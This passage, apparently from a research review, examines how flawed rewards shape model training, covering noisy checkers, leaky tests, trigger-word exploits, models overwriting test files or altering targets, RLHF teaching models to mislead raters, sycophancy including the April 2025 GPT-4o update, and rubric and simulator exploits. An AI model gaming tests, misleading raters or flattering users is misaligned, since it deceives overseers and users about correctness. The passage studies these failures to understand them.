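In mathematics, a model can learn despite even more noise. Lv and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers to those questions were rewarded and right answers were not. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 competition problems still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. J averages 0.2 over all the questions but is −1 on the reversed ones, so by the equation alone, the model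 should get steadily worse at those.

What the model learns on one question probably carries over to the others. Sound arithmetic and algebra earn rewards on all the correctly scored questions, whereas the wrong answers that earn rewards elsewhere have little in common. The second premise of the belief–value argument describes this convergence, which helps even when the checker is wrong about a large minority of cases.

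Other results are less reassuring. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also found in one experiment that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That experiment had a fixed training budget and a penalty for drifting, but it omitted clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can change an output's probability. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a brief check, so the training method caused part of the loss.

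### An experiment with real leaky tests

Real test suites make the same mistakes every time, so drawing more attempts doesn't average them out. Zhang measured how such mistakes affect training, using the collection of short Python problems described earlier. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and thresholds before seeing the data. It compared two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model over five repeated runs of 400 steps. One copy was trained with rewards from the original tests and the other with rewards from the much larger extended set. Both used the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computing.

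The leaky tests inflated the training score but did little measurable harm to the skill. The copy trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward than the other copy, yet it scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 held-out problems graded with extended tests. The 90% confidence interval for that gap runs from −0.42 to +0.74 points, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both copies improved over their starting point, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new problems from the same collection and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval.

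Most of the reward still went to sound programs. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests, and Zhang's audit confirmed that about half of those were wrong, so perhaps 7% of the reward went to programs with real mistakes. The failures were heavily concentrated in training problems that Zhang had flagged beforehand as leaky, where 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems.

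The share of false positives stayed about the same during training, at 14.5% in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last, although the equation for random errors predicts that they would eventually disappear. They persisted because a wrong program that always passes gets the same reward as a right one in the same group, so training doesn't favor either. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, only false positives did, so training reinforced only wrong programs.

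Zhang also checked models that had not yet trained on these rewards for wrong programs that passed the tests. For 9 of 11 persistent kinds of error, these programs showed the characteristic mistake at least as often as the trained models' passing-but-wrong programs did. The tests were therefore rewarding errors the models already made, and did not appear to introduce new ones.

These results come from small models, short problems and short runs. Runs of 800 steps with two other model families showed no growth in false positives, though for one family the statistical test had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise. On held-out problems with leaky tests, the first model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests, which hints at local damage, but a second family showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

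### Delay, plateau and collapse

The leaky tests contained whatever mistakes their writers made. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) chose which mistakes to plant, so they could compare different kinds of error directly. Their models added and subtracted long decimal numbers, a task where a program can always compute the right answer. They gave the checker one flaw at a time and trained the models for up to 500 steps. The table shows how often each model solved new problems on the first attempt.

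| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No flaw | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
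| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random mistakes by the checker mostly delayed learning. Rejecting a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to write their answers differently. When the checker accepted near misses, progress plateaued. The models quickly learned to get close, and by about step 50 the checker accepted almost everything they wrote, so the rewards within a group hardly differed and the models had little left to learn from.

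The checker treated the two trigger words identically, but they had very different effects. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" went on to do the sum properly, while one that learned to write "python" produced something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. Each model adopted a whole style of response that came with the word, rather than just inserting the word into its usual answer, and the program style was useless for arithmetic.

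Egashira and colleagues turned this observation into a measurement they call conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of attempts that contain a trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that attempt $y$ would receive from a perfect checker. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A positive value means that attempts containing the trigger start out better than average. They trained OLMo on 51 three-word triggers to test whether this value and the trigger's initial frequency predicted the outcome. When they rewarded "to the result", a common phrase in correct solutions, accuracy plateaued at 68%. Rewarding "reason step by", which was equally common but associated with worse answers, led the model to repeat its instructions over and over, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers but was rarer. The model stopped using it and reached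 89% accuracy.

The checker's overall error rate before training does not predict any of this. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, yet the models trained with it ended up worse, particularly OLMo. Measuring J only once has the same weakness, because the model's answers change during training, and so does the rate at which the checker accepts wrong ones.

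The effect of a trick also depends on how often it works. When the word "python" produced a false pass only half the time, the models stopped using it and learned almost normally. At 80%, it severely delayed learning but didn't cause a lasting collapse. That fits the earlier example, where a trick wins only if it earns more reward than the alternative. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step also turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using one on every second step.

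The same pattern appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model trained for 250 steps. Still, decimal sums are a narrow test, and each of these flaws was simple enough to describe in a sentence. Gupta and Joshi note that flaws a model can learn to trigger don't yet have a theory comparable to the one for random errors. Of the 46 training studies in their survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and the trained models rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters. None of the studies trained agents on long tasks, where some of the worst cheating described in the previous section occurred.

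### When a model can reach the cheat

A model has to find a trick before training can reinforce it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) made tricks easy to find. The model's task is to write an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. The model also receives the file that checks the expression, and it can rewrite that file or change the problem. Because the arithmetic can be checked exactly, Khalifa and colleagues could compare the reward with the true success rate throughout.

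In the experiment from the previous section, two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The other six improved at the real arithmetic, even though cheating would have received the same reward. One of the two that cheated, Qwen2.5-3B, left the tests alone and changed the target to a number that its own expression already produced.

The effect of training against a flawed test depended on what the model had studied beforehand. Qwen2.5-7B first studied the worked solutions, including the 1.2% that cheated by overwriting the tests. It went on to cheat the same way in 96% of its answers, and its true success rate fell. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the model reached a true success rate of about 78%. The scoring code was just as easy to edit in both runs, and the results differed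 because of how often the model tried to cheat at the outset.

Finding a trick is harder for some models than for others. *Investigating reward hacking*, from EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. The group had trouble getting Qwen 3 models to cheat at all. In one run, the measure of cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward for solving the problems, and many of the apparent cheats were genuine attempts with bugs that the tests had missed.

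Models that are equally able to cheat can also differ in how often they do. After studying examples of 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B could each find about 35% of 13 new kinds when asked to look. Without being asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% and Qwen fewer than 5%. So if one model family learns honestly, that is only weak evidence that another will, even when both are equally good at finding exploits.

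Training can also reward cheating directly without much damage to other abilities. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS 20B in coding environments that all allowed cheating. On new programming tasks with impossible tests, its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%, while its score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, dipped only slightly. A model can therefore pick up a bad habit in one area while keeping most of its other knowledge, so a general test of ability could easily miss the change.

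### Gains from random rewards

One result seems to contradict the theory. A random reward has a J of zero and should teach nothing, yet Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A rising score after training on a flawed checker may therefore be weak evidence of the checker's quality.

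Researchers disagree about the cause. The experimenters attribute it to clipping, which they say biases random updates towards what the model already tends to do. In this case, that was reasoning in a style resembling computer code, which suits these problems. Others suspect that the test problems were in the model's earlier training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and on a fresh benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group finds the effect of clipping too small to matter and reports gains in some models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to the strength of the model. The experiments use different prompts, settings and models, so they don't settle the question.

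Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems. The dispute is a reason to distrust improvements on old benchmarks, especially with the Qwen2.5-Math models, but it is a weaker objection to the other experiments in this section. Lv and colleagues found no learning when they reversed half of the rewards, so their model's gains with 40% reversed depended on the reward carrying some information. Rad and colleagues saw a gain of only 0.6 points when J was zero, and Egashira and colleagues generated new sums that no model could have memorised.

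### Three reasons why skill survives

The simplest explanation is that most of the reward still goes to correct work. This explains well the results with random errors, where learning weakened as J fell and reversed when J became negative. It also explains the results with leaky tests, which rewarded confirmed mistakes only about 7% of the time. But training can change which answers get most of the reward. In the "python" experiment, a rare kind of answer became the usual one, and correct work lost its share of the reward. Anyone relying on this explanation has to keep measuring what gets rewarded as the model changes.

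Another explanation is that cheating itself takes skill. Many models may learn the real task because they are not able enough to find the trick. EleutherAI's trouble with weaker models supports this, as does the model that could only adjust the target of a sum. This protection would shrink as models improve, and it is already weak where a model can cheat by simply overwriting a file. Looking for exploits could also make a model better at programming, since it has to read the tests and understand how they work, but the evidence for this is poor. Khursheed and colleagues found only that other abilities mostly survived, and in *Countdown-Code* the models that cheated most got worse at the real task.

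Training may also teach less than it seems to and mostly select abilities the model already had. This is built into the equation, because if every attempt is wrong, $p$ equals 1 and the rate of change is zero. No checker can help then, since there is no correct attempt to reinforce. A test too flawed to teach new abilities can still be good enough to select existing ones, because it only needs to favour the better of the things a model already does. But it will also preserve any mistakes that pass, as Zhang found.

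Results from Egashira and colleagues show how much training can improve a model by selecting among answers it can already produce. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% of its sums right at the standard setting for randomness, but 53.3% when its choices were made less random. With 16 attempts per problem at the less random setting, it found the right answer to 93.8%, slightly more than the 91.0% it managed after training with a perfect checker. It could therefore already solve nearly everything it appeared to learn, and training made it do so reliably. By contrast, OLMo3-7B's success within 16 attempts rose from 81.0% to 96.2%, which suggests that it also learned to solve problems that had been largely beyond it.

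## How misleading a human rater compares with gaming a test

Human raters also accept some wrong outputs, and a model trained on their ratings can learn which ones they accept. This resembles gaming a test, except that the model gets undeserved reward by giving a person a false belief. Other researchers had already produced misleading models by instructing or training them to mislead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF would also produce them when nobody intended it.

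### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues distinguished three rewards. The true reward records whether an answer is correct. The human reward records whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The training reward is an automatic score used in place of the person's judgment, because paying people to rate every attempt would cost too much.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model received a passage, a question and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The passages came from the QuALITY collection and averaged about 5,000 tokens. One copy of the model trained against a reward model trained on human judgements of such arguments. Another trained against a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses.

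In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote solutions to problems from APPS, a collection with about 34 tests per problem. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they based the reward on tests alone. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, which they defined as the two that the model's early programs passed most often. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two raters' verdicts and higher than the 0.49 correlation between true correctness and raters' verdicts.

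People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
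|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong outputs on the same questions.

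If about half of the answers in the reading task were correct, the raters' J, the measure of a checker's quality from the previous section, is roughly one minus twice their error rate. Training against a stand-in for the raters lowered their J from about 0.18 to 0.04 when the stand-in was the general reward model, and from 0.14 to −0.17 when it was the other. In the second case, the raters would have done better by reversing their verdicts, and another round of training on those verdicts would have made wrong answers more common.

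Carelessness does not explain the change. Raters took the full three minutes to read answers both before and after training. They spent slightly longer checking programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Training had changed the outputs in ways that made errors harder to see. Before training, the model might begin an argument for a wrong answer by defending one choice and end it by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. Some of these programs passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but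 only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the rater's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the true reward and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, this training rewarded the right choice but not a good explanation, so raters often found the arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. On programs, raters became more confident and better calibrated. So the training method could improve correctness when the reward was sound, but anyone comparing the models by approval alone would have tended to pick the less accurate one.

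### How well the result has held up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to build on the experiment but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* They found that the reward models in the reading task were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. The model being trained was given only about the first 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that about 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, in which case the model could do little except guess and argue well.

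They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and required the model to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training. When they used the new model and prompts with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the model could not learn to answer correctly because text was missing, but the decline in its accuracy also depended on the older model or its prompts.

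Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that many developers similarly shorten inputs. The first point does not seem to describe their own raters, who had the passage and could look up a suspicious quotation. The reading task is therefore weak evidence about RLHF as a competent developer would run it.

The programming result holds up better. About a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. However, this was the task whose reward involved no human judgement, so the best remaining evidence that training can teach a model to mislead raters comes from a model trained against two unit tests. It learned to write programs that passed a few simple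 tests, and this misled people who check programs the same way. The raters' mistakes and the reward's had the same cause, so the two were not independent measurements.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training setups and did not rerun the human study, so their result does not show that RLHF is safe from this failure. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that models have misled people in products trained on user feedback. They question how often this happens when developers train on ratings from paid annotators. The original figures come from 45 raters and two small models, so they can't be used to estimate how often current models mislead their raters. The better evidence on current models concerns a narrower fault, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy.

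### From a rater's bias to a model's habit

Sycophancy is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal conduct. That comparison can't show what causes the sycophancy, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which training on human preferences increases it.

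Take a question in which the user states a false belief, and let $s$ be the share of a model's responses that agree with it. Under the training objective in the first section, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the price of drifting from the original model, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. When $\beta$ is large, the multiplier is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the share of agreeing responses changes by about

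$$\Delta s \approx \frac{s(1-s)}{\beta}\,\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

where the two averages are the rewards of responses that agree with the user and of responses that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common if it earns more on average. If the model never agrees with the false belief to begin with, $s$ is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

The bracketed term plays the same role as J, so on a question where agreement gets a higher reward, the reward model acts like a checker with a negative J.

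The reward gap comes from the raters' comparisons. If the reward model can fit those comparisons exactly, the gap depends on the average log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the chance that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. Raters can therefore choose agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction, because a few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

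Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement over correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers also sampled several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the theory predicts, sampling more responses made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement scored higher on average and less common on the rest.

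This is about the same share of bad rewards that Qwen2.5-7B withstood in mathematics. But unlike the wrong answers rewarded there, agreeing responses share an obvious feature, so a model can learn to agree with the user on any subject. The sycophancy results therefore look more like the trigger-word experiments than the random-noise ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early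 assessment and published no experiment separating the causes.

Before release, automated evaluations generally looked good and a small user trial suggested that people liked the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations that governed releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

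The episode is the clearest known case of human approval misleading a developer about a widely used product. It fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also rates the response. A user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it, while an annotator with no stake in the conversation may not. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but it would help explain why Chandna and colleagues consider user ratings the more dangerous kind. People found the problem within days, partly through user feedback, the same kind of evidence that had helped to cause it.

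### Rubrics scored by a judging model

Many tasks, such as answering a medical question, have no test suite, and human ratings are expensive. Developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question. A judging model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share it meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge gives credit and 0 if not. A rubric lies between a test and a rater. Its criteria are explicit and anyone can apply them again, but the judge reads prose and can be wrong about what the prose contains.

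In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors by the judge from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models from different companies served as a reference panel that never influenced training. At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

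With the weak judge, the share of false credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the share of false credits stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

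The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied what it should have stated, or addressed the right topic without making the required claim. The reference panel may share some of these errors.

Even with a better judge, training could improve results on the rubrics while making answers worse overall. On medical questions, the panel using the rubrics preferred the model trained with the strong judge for 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

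The rubrics mostly rewarded the wrong things. About 90% of their weight was for content an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Under a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, nine for points an answer should mention and one against false statements, a short, accurate answer that mentions five of the points scores 0.6. A long one that mentions eight and includes a falsehood scores 0.8, even if the judge applies every criterion perfectly. Consistent with this, Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers became longer and made more incorrect claims during training, but they didn't rewrite the rubrics to test whether the imbalance was the cause. They also ran each setup only once. The stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it by more in science, so better judging helped but wasn't enough.

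*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template no longer earns a predictable reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives priority to criteria that a program can check. Both methods make the existing criteria harder to exploit, but they still can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

### Four differences between tests and raters

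The table compares an ordinary test suite with a person who rates a response by reading it.

| | Test suite | Human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone rerun the verdict? | Yes, usually with the same result | Only by asking again, and the answer may differ |
| Can someone patch the flaw? | Usually, after finding it | Partly, because new ratings carry the same bias |
| Does the error affect the person who must detect it? | Rarely | Often |
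| Does a later event expose it? | Often, when the program meets new inputs | Only if bad advice has a visible result |

A developer can change one line and rerun a test to see whether the result changes, which helps diagnose the test's mistakes but doesn't correct them. It is harder to reconstruct why a human rater preferred a response. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two responses and then explain their choice, but sometimes secretly swapped in the rejected response before they explained. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 such cases, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. A rater's explanation can therefore be a poor record of why they preferred a response, though the experiment doesn't show that they would have chosen differently if asked again.

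Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. If this disagreement is random, it does limited harm because it averages out over many ratings. But it is hard to notice. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels used to train a reward model, the model's measured accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Replacing people with a judging model makes the verdict easier to rerun, but the verdict can still be swayed. When explicitly pressured to change its verdict, a typical judging model in Wu's experiments did so about 91% of the time.

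Shapira and colleagues contrast how the two flaws can be patched. If a unit test rewards a wrong program, it doesn't capture what its designer wanted, and the designer can rewrite it. But a reward model that favours agreement may have learned the raters' preferences perfectly. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) concludes that no amount of preference data can remove the fault, because asking which response is better doesn't separate the better response from the more agreeable one. This is a persuasive argument against collecting more ratings of the same kind, but it doesn't rule out other remedies. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreeing with false beliefs that would stop training from increasing such agreement. To apply it, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model could learn to exploit that detector too. OpenAI withdrew the update and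 added evaluations for sycophancy to its release process, so it patched a flaw in human feedback partly with tests.

The largest difference is in the third row. When a fake compiler passes its visible tests, the tests give the wrong result, but the developer's judgement is unimpaired and they can discover the trick by looking at the code. A sycophantic response affects the judgement of the person who would have to notice the fault. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. In one of the experiments, according to a 2025 version of the same paper, the interaction raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 2.08 points on the rating scale, their rating of the response's quality by 0.63 points, and their trust in the model's performance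 by 0.46 points.

Questioning the model may not help. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may change its answer because it has found a mistake or because it is deferring to the person, and that the two look the same from outside. If an overseer challenges a correct answer, the model can therefore replace it with a wrong one that seems to confirm the challenge.

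*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings that users gave to conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, which suggests that some people came to regret what they had done. It stayed above average when the user had taken on a false picture of reality. These are comparisons between different conversations, and only some users leave ratings, but the pattern makes sense because people see the consequences of a message they regret sending and may have no reason to doubt a false belief.

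### A rater who can run the code

The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment complicate this comparison. They were human raters, but they could run each program, and their error rate still rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

The raters resemble a test suite on most of the four points. Anyone could save the tests they wrote and run them again. Harder tests would have corrected many of their mistakes, and Wen and colleagues knew which programs were wrong only because the programs had failed the full APPS tests. A wrong program that got past a rater would also fail in use as soon as it received an input it handled incorrectly. The raters differ from a test suite in that the code could influence how they chose to check it. Tangled code discouraged them from reading it and left them dependent on a handful of tests, which the programs passed. But the code could not change the result of a test that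 it failed.

A model that grades essays is automatic and repeatable, but it responds to style and confidence much as a person does. Whether the judge is a person or a machine therefore matters less than whether the verdict rests on something the output can't influence, such as the result of running a program, or on the impression the output makes on the reader.

A person's verdict can depend on how much time they have. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people who read the passages without a time limit. Other people, who had three minutes with the same passages, accepted most of the wrong answers that the trained models argued for. More time would help much less with the conflicts that participants brought to Cheng and colleagues, because there was no passage to check or program to run that would establish who ought to apologise.

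## Simulator exploits and the test of the physical world

Running a robot shows whether it can walk, but physical trials are slow and can break the robot. Developers therefore often do much of the training in a physics simulator, a program that calculates how bodies move and collide. The simulator uses the current state of the robot and its surroundings, along with the robot's next action, to calculate the state a fraction of a second later. It repeats this until the trial ends, and a reward function scores the outcome, for instance by how far the robot traveled.

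A simulator is therefore a measuring device that stands in for a physical trial, and it has its own errors. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists them. Most simulators treat robots and objects as perfectly rigid and assume that motors respond instantly. They rarely model the voltage drop as a battery drains, and they simplify friction and contact to run quickly. A policy, the learned rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements, can score well by exploiting any of these errors.

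### From a contact error to a way of moving

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use digital evolution, a search that copies high-scoring designs with random changes over many generations. In one, Nick Cheney's team evolved soft-bodied creatures to travel across simulated ground. To save computing time, the simulator took larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells.

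Large time steps can create energy from nothing in a simulation. Many simulators treat the ground as a stiff spring that pushes back harder the deeper a body sinks. Suppose a 1 kg block hits the ground at 1 metre per second, the spring pushes back with 10,000 newtons per metre of depth, and gravity is negligible.

1. With a time step of 1 millisecond, the block sinks 1 millimetre before the simulator registers the contact. The ground pushes back with 10 newtons, which changes the block's speed by only 0.01 metres per second in the next step. Over many such steps the block slows, stops and rebounds at about the speed it arrived with.
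2. With a time step of 20 milliseconds, the block sinks 20 millimetres before the simulator registers the contact. The ground now pushes with 200 newtons for a full 20 milliseconds, which changes the block's velocity by 4 metres per second.
3. The block therefore leaves the ground at 3 metres per second. Its energy of motion has risen from 0.5 to 4.5 joules, and nothing supplied the difference.

Cheney's creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them large time steps and let their lowest cells sink into the ground undetected. The simulator then pushed those cells out again, and the resulting vibration moved the creatures quickly across the surface. Selection could produce this result without any information about time steps, because a slightly smaller creature that happened to drift further scored higher and left more offspring.

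A reinforcement learner can find such an error in the same way. If a random movement presses a foot into the ground and the robot shoots forward, training reinforces the movement. The movement would fail on real ground, because a passive floor never returns more energy than a foot puts in. Cheney's team fixed the simulator by adding damping at the ground, raising the minimum size of a creature and changing how the program chose its time step.

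### What other searches have found

Karl Sims met similar problems when he evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s. Some swam at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts, because errors from simulating motion in time steps added energy. Others knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that shot them into the air.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and it quickly got nearly perfect scores. The software was applying forces too large for the simulator to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put every atom at the same point. After physicists patched their model to forbid this, the search produced arrangements that broke another physical law.

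In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to the designer's false assumptions about the simulator, though they grant that such cases can seem irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator bugs. But a system that manages real traffic could also exploit security holes in the routing software if its designer had tacitly assumed there were none.

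Some tricks from the same collections break no physical law. Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, and the creatures evolved into tall towers that fell over. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. A real arm could do the same, so moving the policy onto hardware would not prevent the trick.

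### Measuring the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the performance gap of a particular policy $\pi$:

$$G(\pi) = |\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,|$$

where $J$ is the reward the policy earns on average. A policy can have a small performance gap even in a crude simulator, provided it doesn't rely on anything the simulator gets wrong.

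Researchers often also want to know whether the policy that does better in simulation does better in reality. Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) by scanning a laboratory room into a simulator and running nine navigation policies in both. The 405 runs on the physical robot took about 40 hours. In simulation, all but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time, while their success on the robot varied widely. The correlation between the two success rates was only 0.18, where 1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly.

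Much of the problem came from how the simulator handled walls. The simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, as characters do in many video games, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped as soon as its bumper touched anything. Turning off sliding in the simulator raised the correlation to 0.844. The original settings closely resembled those of a public competition held that year, so the competition's ranking might not have held on real robots.

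A general-purpose simulation can even mislead about which policy is better. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between performance on a general benchmark and on real robots, but 0.895 for a simulation matched to the real set-up. A high correlation doesn't make the scores accurate, because a simulator that overstated every success rate by 30 points would still have a correlation of 1. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports that correlation is also unstable when the policies do about equally well in reality. It recommends also counting the pairs of policies that the simulation ranks in the wrong order, weighted by how much their real results differ.

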